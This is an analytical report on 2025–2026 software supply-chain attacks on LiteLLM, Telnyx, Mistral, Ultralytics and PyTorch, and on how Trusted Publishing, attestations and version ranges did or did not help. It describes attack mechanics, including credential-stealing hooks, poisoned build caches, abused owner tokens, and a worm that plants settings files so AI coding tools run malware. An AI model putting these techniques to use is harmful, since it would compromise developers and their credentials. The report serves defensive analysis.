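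LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use more than 100 language-model services through the same interface. A script in its build system installed the newest version of the scanner Trivy each time it ran, without checking a hash. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists two other weaknesses: every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment held the token for publishing to PyPI. When the malicious scanner ran, it could read the token and send it to the attackers.

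Changing any one of these arrangements would probably have prevented the LiteLLM compromise. Pinning Trivy to version 0.69.3, as LiteLLM's developers later did, would have kept the malware out. If the scan had run in a separate environment, the scanner could not have read the PyPI token, and with Trusted Publishing there would have been no stored token to steal. LiteLLM has since moved to Trusted Publishing, but attackers still published a malicious version through its release pipeline in October.

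On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They uploaded both directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The project's GitHub page had no release matching either version, but pip does not check GitHub for releases when it installs a package from PyPI.

Both versions contained a credential stealer that collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. It encrypted this data and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's but wasn't. It also installed a program that checked about every 50 minutes for new code to download and run. If the stealer was running on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs together, it tried to install this program on every machine.

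### Discovery through a bug

In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the code of LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes requests on to language models. Version 1.82.8 also had a hook that ran whenever Python started. The hook ran the malware by starting another copy of Python, which triggered the hook again, and so on until the machine ran out of resources.

This happened to an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the engineer had not asked for LiteLLM. An add-on for the code editor Cursor had brought it in as a transitive dependency. The engineer traced the crash using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and the company alerted PyPI and LiteLLM.

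The hook exposed more people to the malware but also led to its discovery. FutureSearch did not add version 1.82.7 to its warning until 12:30 UTC, nearly two hours after the upload, and might have taken much longer without the crashes in 1.82.8. The attackers apparently tried to delay the news. Someone using the owner's GitHub account closed the public report as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam.

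PyPI received 13 reports of malware in LiteLLM and quarantined the project. By 16:00 UTC, PyPI and the developers had deleted both versions.

### Where the accounts disagree

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is much more likely to be right, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and gives both intervals that make up the total. The first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour 12 minutes later (the missing minute is presumably rounding). Counting from the upload at 10:39, the first report came at about 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. On LiteLLM's figure, PyPI would have acted at about 11:19, well before the first report.

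Someone who installed LiteLLM at noon would be safe according to LiteLLM's figure but at risk according to PyPI's. LiteLLM's advice is more cautious than its figure, since it treats anyone who installed or upgraded with pip before 16:00 as possibly affected.

The attackers probably got the token from CircleCI. Dholakia and Jaff write that the whole build ran there, with the PyPI credentials stored in its environment, so the attackers would not have needed anybody's password. LiteLLM's early notice suggested instead that someone had compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. GitHub Actions, a competing service, is another possible source because the attackers had altered Trivy's components there, but Korolevski and Polkovnychenko found that LiteLLM's script downloaded the scanner itself, not one of those components.

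The remaining disagreement is about when the malware ran. PyPI says it "ran on install". Datadog looked at where the code was in each version and reached a more precise answer:

| Version | When the malware ran |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | When a program imported LiteLLM's proxy code |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Whenever Python started, and when a program imported the proxy code |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | When a program imported the package |

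Datadog's account fits how Python works. The start-up hook was inside a wheel, and Averlon points out in *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg*, a notice about a later attack, that installing a wheel does not run the package's code. The difference between installing and running hardly matters for 1.82.8, because the malware would run the next time anyone used Python in that environment. It could matter a lot for 1.82.7, since a developer who installed that version and never used the proxy may have lost nothing, although Datadog advises against assuming so without proof.

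### Telnyx and the wider campaign

Three days later, on 27 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of telnyx, a package for adding phone calls and messages to programs. When imported, the package downloaded what looked like a sound file, ringtone.wav, with a credential stealer hidden in the audio data. The stealer encrypted the stolen data with the same public key that the LiteLLM stealer had used. Only the holder of the matching private key could read the data, so the same group almost certainly carried out both attacks.

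Telnyx was exposed for 3 hours 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM, even though PyPI quarantined it automatically. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and the quarantine followed almost two hours later.

PyPI traces the exposed tokens for both LiteLLM and Telnyx to Trivy. If that is right, both packages were victims of the same earlier theft, and the LiteLLM malware did not steal the Telnyx token. In that case, the attackers either held the Telnyx token for days before using it or published with it soon after a later scan.

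The group, which calls itself TeamPCP, used other stolen credentials on other services. Less than a day after the attack on Trivy, Eriksen (2026), in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, reported a new worm in 47 npm packages. On each infected machine, the worm looked for npm tokens, found out which packages each token could publish, and released a new version of every one containing the worm. It copied the original description pages into the new versions so that nothing looked out of place. On 23 March the attackers altered tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

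### A reproduction number for stolen credentials

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. The same idea can show when credential theft sustains itself. Let N be the number of machines that run a malicious version before someone stops it. Let h be the share of those machines that hold working publishing rights for some other project, and let a be the share of those rights that the attackers use to publish more malware. The average number of new projects hijacked from each hijacked project is then

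R = N × h × a

Suppose 10,000 machines run a malicious version and 0.5% of them hold publishing rights, which gives the attackers 50 sets of rights. If they use 4% of these to hijack two more projects, R is 2. If the same thing happens at each of those projects, the number of newly hijacked projects doubles every round, and the fifth round adds 32.

If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The expected total, including the first project, is then 1/(1 − R), or two projects when R is 0.5.

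The table shows how R changes with each factor. All the values are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Machines (N) | Share with publishing rights (h) | Share abused (a) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 0.5% | 4% | 2 |
| A faster quarantine | 2,500 | 0.5% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Fewer stored tokens | 10,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.4 |
| A worm that publishes automatically | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 25 |

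As the last row shows, worms are much more dangerous than attackers who work by hand, because a worm can try every token within seconds of finding it, while people have to sort through what they steal and choose which projects to attack. Faster reporting and fewer stored tokens can still push R below 1, but with R at 25 they would have to cut the combined value of the other two factors to less than a twenty-fifth of its current level.

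Real values are hard to find. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, but this is a poor estimate of N, because a build server may download the same version many times and some of those copies never ran. The value of h probably varies widely between packages, because people who install tools for programmers are more likely to publish packages themselves than people who install a finished application.

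The formula also assumes that each theft leads to a different project. But several infected machines may hold tokens for the same project, and as an outbreak grows, a larger share of the stolen tokens will belong to projects the attackers have already hijacked. R therefore falls over time even if nobody intervenes.

### The worm that reached Mistral

In May 2026 a version of the Shai-Hulud worm reached both npm and PyPI. The attackers first broke into the automated build system of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools for building websites. On 11 May they published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

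By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted malicious versions of 169 npm packages. TanStack accounted for 42 of them, so the attack had spread to 127 others, or about three for each original package. The day's total is not enough to determine R without knowing how many rounds there were. R was about 3 if there was one round, and about 1.3 if there were two of equal strength, since 42 × (1.3 + 1.3²) is roughly 127. With many rounds it could have been as low as 0.75, in which case the outbreak was already dying out.

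Counting packages also exaggerates the number of separate thefts, because one set of publishing rights can cover many packages. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) found 65 malicious packages from one company, the automation software maker UiPath. Besides TanStack, the affected npm publishers it names include UiPath, Mistral, OpenSearch, Squawk, TallyUI and BeProduct. If the worm took their tokens that day, one hijacked publisher led to at least six others, which is a better measure of the thefts than the package count. However, TeamPCP had been collecting credentials for weeks and may have used some of the older ones.

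The French AI company Mistral publishes packages that let programs use its models. Attackers uploaded malicious versions of three of its npm packages late on 11 May, and of its Python package, mistralai, shortly after midnight UTC. Mistral (2026) traces the attack to one developer's infected device and says its wider infrastructure was unaffected.

The malware in the npm versions did not work because it reused code from the TanStack attack and tried to run a file under the name used there, which did not exist in Mistral's packages. The malware in the Python version, mistralai 2.4.6, worked. When imported on Linux, the package downloaded a second program called transformers.pyz, presumably named to look like something from Hugging Face, and ran it in the background to collect credentials. PyPI removed the version after about three hours.

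It is less certain how the attackers got permission to publish mistralai on PyPI. SafeDep notes that the npm malware looked for npm and GitHub tokens but not for the file where developers usually keep PyPI credentials. It suggests the attackers found the credentials in a build machine's environment variables or got them some other way. Mistral's infected device is another plausible source, since a developer may well have had both npm and PyPI tokens on it. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) adds that the project normally used Trusted Publishing and that the upload bypassed it. The project must therefore still have allowed uploads by another method.

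It is also unclear whether mistralai 2.4.6 could spread by itself. OSV's malware database entry *MAL-2026-3608* (2026) says it would infect every package it had access to. But SafeDep could not recover the second program before the attackers' server became unavailable, and Averlon describes its behaviour as unknown. The entry may instead describe the npm worm from the same campaign.

The mistralai package does not seem to have started an outbreak on PyPI. SafeDep found only one other malicious PyPI package in the attack, version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, which checks the output of language models. A likely reason is that N in the formula was smaller, because the Python malware ran only when imported and did nothing on Windows or macOS, whereas the TanStack malware on npm ran during installation. Another possible reason is that the npm worm republished packages automatically, as JFrog describes,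 while nobody has shown that the Python version did.

The worm had another way to spread that R does not include. It used stolen GitHub tokens to add settings files to other projects' repositories, which made Claude Code and the code editor VS Code run the malware when a developer opened the project. It seems to have avoided each project's main branch, where a change would attract more attention, and targeted the branches where developers prepare new features. This method could reach developers who had never installed a malicious package and who might have publishing rights of their own.

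Somebody released the worm's source code on 12 May, so other groups could soon do the same, and Unit 42 reports that copycats had already appeared. In August, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported another npm worm on a larger scale. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) counts both ChainDrop and the May attack as examples of the same cycle of token theft.

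Antipov (2026) reports in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that by September a single worm had hit npm and PyPI at the same time. It ran when people used the infected code rather than when they installed it, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

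## When the official release pipeline builds the malware

A project that uses Trusted Publishing doesn't need to keep a PyPI token that malware could steal. PyPI accepts releases from a named release pipeline instead, so an attacker who can influence that pipeline can publish malware as an official release. This happened to Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, in December 2024, and to LiteLLM in October 2026, seven months after attackers had used a stolen token against LiteLLM.

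### How a pipeline gets permission to publish

Suppose filelock's maintainers want GitHub Actions to publish their releases. They first register the pipeline with PyPI by entering the owner and name of their GitHub repository and the name of a workflow, the file of instructions that GitHub follows to build and publish the package. Each release then goes through four steps:

1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement of which repository and workflow is running.
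2. It sends this to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with those the maintainers registered.
3. If they match, PyPI returns a publishing token that works only for filelock and expires after 15 minutes.
4. The workflow uploads the new files with that token.

A publishing token found in an old log is useless, but anyone who can change the workflow may be able to get a new one. PyPI checks the repository and the workflow's file name, but not the branch (line of development) the workflow came from. An attacker with permission to add code could therefore alter the workflow on a side branch and run it there.

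Maintainers can prevent this with a GitHub environment, a setting that can limit releases to certain branches or make them wait for a chosen person's approval. Maintainers have to set up the environment on GitHub and also tell PyPI to require it. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, a workflow that skips the environment can still publish if the project has only done the GitHub step, and PyPI gave no warning about this. PyPI noticed the problem while investigating the Ultralytics attack, although it made no difference in that case.

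### What an attestation proves

Since November 2024, PyPI has also accepted attestations, which let other people check where a file came from. The pipeline creates a new key pair and sends the public key, along with its GitHub identity token, to Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. Sigstore returns a certificate that links the key to the repository and workflow and expires after a few minutes. The pipeline then signs the file's name and hash with the private key and deletes that key. The signature goes into a public log whose existing entries cannot be changed. PyPI checks that the attestation matches the registered pipeline, then publishes the attestation with the file.

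No one has to guard a signing key for years, which was one of the main objections to PEP 480. However, a valid attestation answers only some of the questions a user might have:

| Question | Answer from a valid attestation |
|---|---|
| Is this the file that the pipeline signed? | Yes |
| Which repository and workflow signed it? | Yes, as long as GitHub and Sigstore are working honestly |
| Did everything in the file come from that repository? | No, because the build may use other code, stored files or tools |
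| Did the maintainers want this release? | No, because an attacker may have started the workflow |
| Is the file safe? | No |

Most PyPI projects do not have attestations. PyPI's review of 2025 reports that more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing, or about 7% of the projects that piwheels counted the following March. These projects tend to be active, since more than 20% of the files uploaded during the year came through Trusted Publishing. About 17% of uploads included an attestation.

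pip does not check attestations by default. If a project has attested every release for a year and then publishes one without an attestation, pip installs it as usual. In its account of the Ultralytics attack, PyPI expected installers eventually to record where a project's files normally come from, so that a change would be obvious before installation.

### Ultralytics and the poisoned cache

Ultralytics publishes the popular YOLO models, which find objects in images. Its GitHub repository had a workflow that tidied the code in every pull request, a proposed change that anyone with a GitHub account can submit. GitHub normally runs such workflows without access to the project's secrets, but this one used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which runs with the project's own permissions.

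The workflow also inserted the name of the pull request's branch into a command. The attacker submitted pull requests from branches whose names were commands, and GitHub's machine ran those commands without a maintainer having to read or accept the proposed code. The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the same kind of flaw to Ultralytics in August 2024. The developers fixed it, but a later change brought it back.

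The attacker could not yet publish anything, because a different workflow built the releases. But the two workflows shared a cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded files so that later runs start faster. The attacker put altered files into the cache, and the release workflow used them in the next build. The correct workflow in the correct repository then uploaded version 8.3.41 to PyPI with a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

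The developers removed 8.3.41 and released 8.3.42 to replace it, but the new version contained the same malware, probably because the pipeline was still using the poisoned cache. Ultralytics' founder, Glenn Jocher, confirmed that both versions were malicious and announced 8.3.43 as the fix. Then 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 appeared, and they also contained malware.

Jocher's announcement and PyPI's account agree on the first two versions, but Jocher wrote before the second attack and treated the problem as solved. According to PyPI, the attacker published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with an ordinary API token that the workflow could still read. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. Repairing the workflow and clearing the cache did not stop an attacker who already had the token.

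PyPI's account is also easier to verify because it relies on public records. The first two versions had attestations and entries in Sigstore's log, so investigators knew the releases had come through the project's workflow and not from a stolen token. The malware therefore had to be in the source code or added during the build. The source code was clean, so investigators examined the build and eventually traced the problem to the cache. The last two versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token.

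Without these records, investigators would also have had to consider a stolen password, a malicious maintainer and a fault in PyPI. The attestations made the investigation much shorter, but they did not protect anyone who installed the package. If pip had required an attestation from the usual workflow, it would have rejected 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42.

PyPI proposed looking for API tokens that a project has stopped using since it moved to Trusted Publishing, because the project can probably revoke them. It can't ban API tokens for all projects that use Trusted Publishing, since some also publish from platforms it does not support. Uploads can therefore still bypass a project's trusted pipeline, as happened in May 2026 when attackers uploaded a malicious version of mistralai.

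### A typo fix that led to PyTorch's build machines

In August 2023, more than a year before the Ultralytics attack, Khan and another researcher, John Stawinski, showed that an outsider could take over part of PyTorch's release process. They reported their findings to Meta, where PyTorch began, and released no malicious package.

GitHub usually runs each workflow on a fresh virtual machine and deletes the machine afterwards. PyTorch needs unusual hardware and a lot of computing power, so it also ran workflows on its own machines, called self-hosted runners. Some of these kept running between jobs, so anything one job left behind could affect later ones.

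GitHub's default setting required a maintainer's approval only for workflows from people who had never contributed to the project. The researchers corrected a typo in PyTorch's documentation. Once a maintainer had accepted the fix, they could submit a pull request that ran their own code on one of PyTorch's machines without approval.

They left a program running there and waited for other jobs. Some of those jobs had tokens that could change PyTorch's repository, and the researchers used one to run another workflow that gave them access to more secrets. They obtained GitHub tokens for dozens of PyTorch's repositories and keys to its Amazon cloud storage. With these they could have replaced files in PyTorch's GitHub releases or uploaded malicious builds to the storage from which users download PyTorch.

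The torchtriton attacker reached only users of the Linux nightly builds, and only because of how pip chooses between two indexes. Someone with the keys that Khan and Stawinski obtained could have targeted people who installed stable releases from PyTorch's own index. They would have typed the right name, used the right index and received a file whose hash matched.

### Levels of build security

Both attacks worked because one build could affect another. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard that grades how well a project protects its builds, addresses this. It relies on provenance, a record of how a package was built and from what. An attestation can carry this record.

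| SLSA build level | What the project needs | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance for each package | Releasing the wrong code by mistake |
| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the provenance | Changing the package or its provenance after the build |
| 3 | A build service that isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from the project's own build steps | Tampering with a build from inside another build |

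Level 3 requires a build service to prevent one build from putting false entries into a cache that another build uses, which would have stopped the first Ultralytics attack. It also requires the service to run each build on a clean machine, which would have kept Khan and Stawinski's program from waiting for later jobs.

SLSA's build levels do not cover how a project decides which source code to build. A level 3 service that receives malicious source code will build it in isolation and sign accurate provenance for the result. SLSA has since added levels for source code, the highest of which requires two trusted people to review each change. That requirement depends on repository settings that somebody must be able to change.

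### LiteLLM's exposed key

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to a running copy of LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool that lets AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. Wang (2026) calls the platform an experimental project in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, but Dholakia and Jaffer had presented it as "our biggest bet yet" in *May Townhall Updates*.

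LiteLLM's staff soon noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and made a note to revoke the keys in it. But nobody revoked the master key, which kept working for more than four months. Overwriting a file in a public repository offers little protection, because other people may already have copied it and GitHub often keeps the old version available to anyone who has its identifier.

The platform needed a GitHub token to submit the agents' proposals. LiteLLM had given it the token of an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, with all of that person's rights. A separate account that could only propose changes to a few repositories would presumably have been enough.

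On 10 October, the attackers used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token, which let them do anything in LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. Two-factor authentication did not stop them, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the owner has passed both checks. GitHub also asks people to reconfirm their identity before some sensitive actions, but Wang explains that this does not apply to such tokens.

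The attackers then added workflows to side branches of internal repositories. These workflows sent out whatever secrets the company's build system could read, including GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports finding such workflows in LiteLLM's repository, and their date matches LiteLLM's account. The attackers also got into several other internal systems, where they mainly looked for keys to AI model providers.

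### How the attackers used the release pipeline

LiteLLM keeps its release workflow in a separate repository, project-releaser, which fetches the LiteLLM code and builds it. The attackers put a malicious copy of the code in another repository and proposed that project-releaser fetch from there instead. Only a few people could approve changes to project-releaser, so the proposal failed. The attackers then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly.

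One person still had to start the release and another had to approve it. Usually an authorised engineer started each release, and the approval came from a special account that worked only on one physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to release bug fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attackers used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

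The malicious version, 1.107.0, reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, or 4:40 a.m. in California. The company behind LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and installation from PyPI stopped by 13:23. The company also distributes LiteLLM as Docker images, which remained available until 14:20 because it took time to wake the people who could remove them. The affected images included the one labelled "latest", which Docker downloads when a user doesn't specify a version (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*).

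Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, describe the malware as a credential stealer with a back door that used start-up hooks to run whenever Python started. The malware also took the model providers' keys from the LiteLLM proxy's database, so one infected server could expose every AI account a company used.

LiteLLM at first believed that the attackers had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum. The company now says that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete and that its account of 23 October replaces them. The correction changes the lesson for other projects. If the token had leaked through logs, the remedy would be to keep secrets out of them, but the later account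 points to an unrevoked key and a token with far too much power.

LiteLLM also said on the day of the attack that the attackers had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The later account makes this hard to accept, because the restrictions on project-releaser and the approval rule both depended on settings that the owner could change, and the attackers had used the owner's token to steal the engineers' tokens. Once they had the owner's token, the other controls could only delay them.

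### How much a second approval adds

A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose that each person's token has a 1% chance of theft in a year and that the thefts are independent. If a release needs two particular people, the chance that an attacker gets both tokens is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%. If any two of ten engineers are enough, the attacker needs at least two tokens out of ten, and the chance is

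1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.0043

or about 0.4%. But if a single owner can switch off the rule, the chance is at least 1% in both cases, because the attacker can steal the owner's token instead. The approval rule then makes very little difference to the total risk.

Wang similarly argues that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule that LiteLLM itself relaxed that week. The attackers probably used separate identities because a release that one engineer starts and another approves looks normal in the logs. The stricter rule might still have helped, since the attackers would have had to disable it and somebody might have noticed, although nobody had noticed when they disabled the restrictions on project-releaser.

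### Why the changes after March did not prevent this

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and published the first version from the new pipeline, 1.83.0, on 30 March. The company fixed the weaknesses that the March attackers had used, but in October the attackers got in a different way.

| Weakness in March | Change after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| The build installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner | LiteLLM fixed the version | The attackers did not need the scanner |
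| All build steps shared one environment | Separate environments for different steps | The build received malicious source code from the start |
| The build system stored a PyPI token | Trusted Publishing | PyPI gave the pipeline a new token, as designed |
| Users could not confirm that a release came from LiteLLM | Plans for signed build provenance | The release did come from LiteLLM's pipeline |

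LiteLLM had hoped that provenance and the other changes would let users be confident that its releases were "safe and from us". Provenance can support only the claim that a release came from LiteLLM. Version 1.107.0 came from LiteLLM's official pipeline and stole users' credentials.

Keeping the release workflow in a separate repository protects it from people who can change only LiteLLM's main code, but it may also have made provenance less informative. An attestation identifies the repository whose workflow ran, here project-releaser. A user who saw that name would have had no reason to suspect that project-releaser had fetched the source code from somewhere else.

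A comparison with the public source code did reveal the problem. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the source archive on PyPI with LiteLLM's repository. The repository's v1.107.0 tag pointed to code with the version number 1.108.0. The archive matched code from about two hours later, except for five edited files. One of these had an extra line in the build settings that added the malware to the wheels and was in no public version of LiteLLM's code.

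An installer could not easily have automated the same check. The other four edits were harmless and also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases, because its pipeline normally changes those files during a build. A tool that rejected every difference would therefore have rejected those releases too. The malware files were also missing from the source archive, so anyone who read only the archive would have had to notice a single line. The comparison could work as a routine defence only if projects made their builds reproducible or at least published the changes their pipelines make.

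### Who controls the pipeline

When a project adopts signing and Trusted Publishing, its users no longer have to trust everyone who might hold a PyPI token. They have to trust whoever controls the pipeline, which can include many more people and programs than the project's list of maintainers suggests:

- the owners of the GitHub organisation, who can change its rules
- everyone who can edit the release workflow or approve a release
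- the authors of the tools, caches and other components that the build uses
- any service that stores one of these people's tokens, as LiteLLM's agent platform did
- GitHub and Sigstore, which vouch for the pipeline's identity.

In the Ultralytics attack, users depended even on a stranger who submitted a pull request. LiteLLM's users depended on an experimental tool that most of them had probably never heard of and that was not part of the package they installed. Neither the stranger nor the tool would have appeared in the packages' lists of dependencies.

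In both cases, the signature was valid and its contents were true, so a stricter signature check would not have helped.

### The case for Trusted Publishing

Defenders of Trusted Publishing can fairly reply that it was meant to stop the theft of stored tokens, not to show that code is safe. Such theft is a common way to attack PyPI projects, and Trusted Publishing prevents it well. In March, LiteLLM's attackers needed only to read one token from a build machine. In October they had to find an exposed key, take an owner's token, steal two more, prepare a false repository and turn off the protections on project-releaser. This took at least 11 days and left traces on GitHub that investigators could follow. A more alert company might have caught them before the release.

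Attestations would also become more useful if installers checked them. An installer could record that a project's releases normally come from a certain workflow and refuse any release that comes from elsewhere. This would have blocked the second pair of Ultralytics versions, and probably the malicious mistralai release too if that project's earlier releases had attestations. It would not have blocked the March attack on LiteLLM, because the project had no trusted pipeline then, so an installer would have had nothing to compare the release with.

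PyPI recommends removing dangerous triggers and shared caches from release workflows, fixing the versions of build tools and using Trusted Publishing. This advice would have prevented the first Ultralytics attack. PyPI also suggests that a few such practices are enough to avoid becoming a target, because each one makes an attack much harder. That looks too optimistic after October 2026, when LiteLLM was attacked again even though it had followed much of the advice. Attackers presumably chose it because its users' servers hold so many valuable keys. A project that is less attractive to attackers may well be safe with the same precautions.

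The strongest argument for the scheme is that the alternatives are worse. A project that went back to stored tokens would still have a pipeline attackers could take over, and it would also have a token they could steal.

### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM first locked its public registries so that nobody could publish more images. Once it suspected that the attackers had taken over GitHub accounts, it removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident they had not reached. It also began revoking every token for internal systems and outside services, whether or not there was evidence of theft. This was disruptive, but it avoided repeating the mistake of May, when staff chose which keys to revoke and missed one.

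The company also changed how it signs its Docker images. Until mid-November it signed them with a stored key, and users checked the signatures against the matching public key. The release notes in *pypi litellm 1.93.0* gave two ways to get that public key. The recommended way used the identifier of a specific commit, which nobody can reassign to different contents. The more convenient way used a version tag and relied on GitHub's rules against moving tags. Someone with an owner's token could have switched those rules off.

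LiteLLM replaced the signing key on 23 October and stopped using a stored key on 15 November. Its pipeline now signs images through Sigstore with keys that last only a few minutes. The December release notes, collected in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), recommend a check that requires a signature from the release workflow on project-releaser's main branch.

This protects users from a stolen signing key, but the October attackers did not need to steal one. They changed project-releaser and ran its own release workflow, so their images would probably have passed the new check too. Tighter control over who can change that repository and where the owners' tokens are kept would stop a repeat.

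Trail of Bits, the company that audited PyPI, also looked for flaws in LiteLLM's code and proposed fixes under a programme it runs with OpenAI. This should make LiteLLM's servers harder to break into, but securing the release pipeline is a separate problem.

LiteLLM will first release fixes for the most serious flaws to a private registry. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have had time to update. Customers who used LiteLLM's existing private release were unaffected by the October attack. Everyone else will go on running the flawed version until the public release. Those who install the private fix early will have to trust LiteLLM's pipeline more than before, because they will have no public source code to compare the fix with.

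## How a bad release reaches frameworks and applications

A malicious release on PyPI does harm only after an installer selects it and Python runs its code. In LiteLLM's case, many of the people at risk had never chosen the package, because agent frameworks and other tools install it as a transitive dependency.

### Version ranges

A package can require one exact version of a dependency, accept a range or set no limit, and pip normally installs the newest version that fits. DSPy, a framework for writing programs that use language models, depends on LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists DSPy, CrewAI, MLflow, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix as tools that could bring in the malicious March versions of LiteLLM because they did not require an exact version.

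The table shows what someone installing DSPy at noon UTC on 24 March would have received under different requirements. The requirements are invented examples.

| If DSPy required LiteLLM | pip would have installed |
|---|---|
| In any version | 1.82.8, malicious |
| 1.80 or later | 1.82.8, malicious |
| 1.80 or later, but below 2 | 1.82.8, malicious |
| 1.82.0 or later, but below 1.83 | 1.82.8, malicious |
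| 1.80 or later, but below 1.82 | 1.81.16, clean |
| Exactly 1.82.6 | 1.82.6, clean |

A framework that accepted only patch releases of version 1.82 would still have let the malware in, because the attackers numbered their releases 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly after the last clean release, 1.82.6.

Framework developers have good reasons to avoid requiring exact versions of their dependencies. pip installs only one version of a package in each environment, so if DSPy required exactly LiteLLM 1.82.6 and another tool required 1.81.16, nobody could install both in the same environment. Users would also have to wait for a new release of DSPy to get a security fix for LiteLLM.

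FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM. At the time of the attack, 2,054 of them, or 88%, allowed the malicious versions.

| Requirement for LiteLLM | Packages | Share | Allowed the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| A lower limit only | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| An upper limit above 1.82.8 | 383 | 16% | Yes |
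| An upper limit below 1.82.7 | 74 | 3% | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | 9% | No |

Of the 457 packages that had an upper version limit, 84% set it too high to protect them, presumably because many developers wanted to exclude only a future version 2.

The count gives every package equal weight, although some have far more users than others. For example, *pydantic-ai-litellm*, which connects LiteLLM to the Pydantic AI framework, had about 21,300 downloads in 30 days, according to PyPI Stats. DSPy or CrewAI could spread a bad release much further. FutureSearch also left out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package. For instance, depscope's *langchain-litellm* entry lists LiteLLM among that add-on's four dependencies, but a program that requires only the add-on would not appear in the count.

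A lock file made before the attack would have overridden all these ranges, but only for the project that used it. If DSPy's developers had locked LiteLLM at 1.82.6 for their own tests, their users would still have received whatever DSPy's published range allowed.

### How many installations took the malicious versions

According to PyPI, LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. The malicious March versions were available for 152 minutes. At the average rate, the total number of installations in that time would have been

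1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Their share was therefore about

119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations had no fixed version and took the latest release. The two ends of its weekly figure give a slightly wider range of 39–53%.

The calculation also assumes a steady rate. The attack happened around midday in Europe on a Tuesday, when build machines are probably busier than average, since the average includes nights and weekends. If the true rate was 2,500 a minute, the share falls to 31%.

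FutureSearch reports only 46,996 downloads because it took 11:25 UTC as the time of the quarantine and counted the first 46 minutes. By PyPI's timing, the quarantine came at about 13:11. The two totals are compatible if installers fetched the other 72,000 copies in the remaining 106 minutes. In the shorter count, installers fetched 1.82.8 more than six times as often as any safe version, and uv, whose users often have lock files, accounted for more of the safe downloads.

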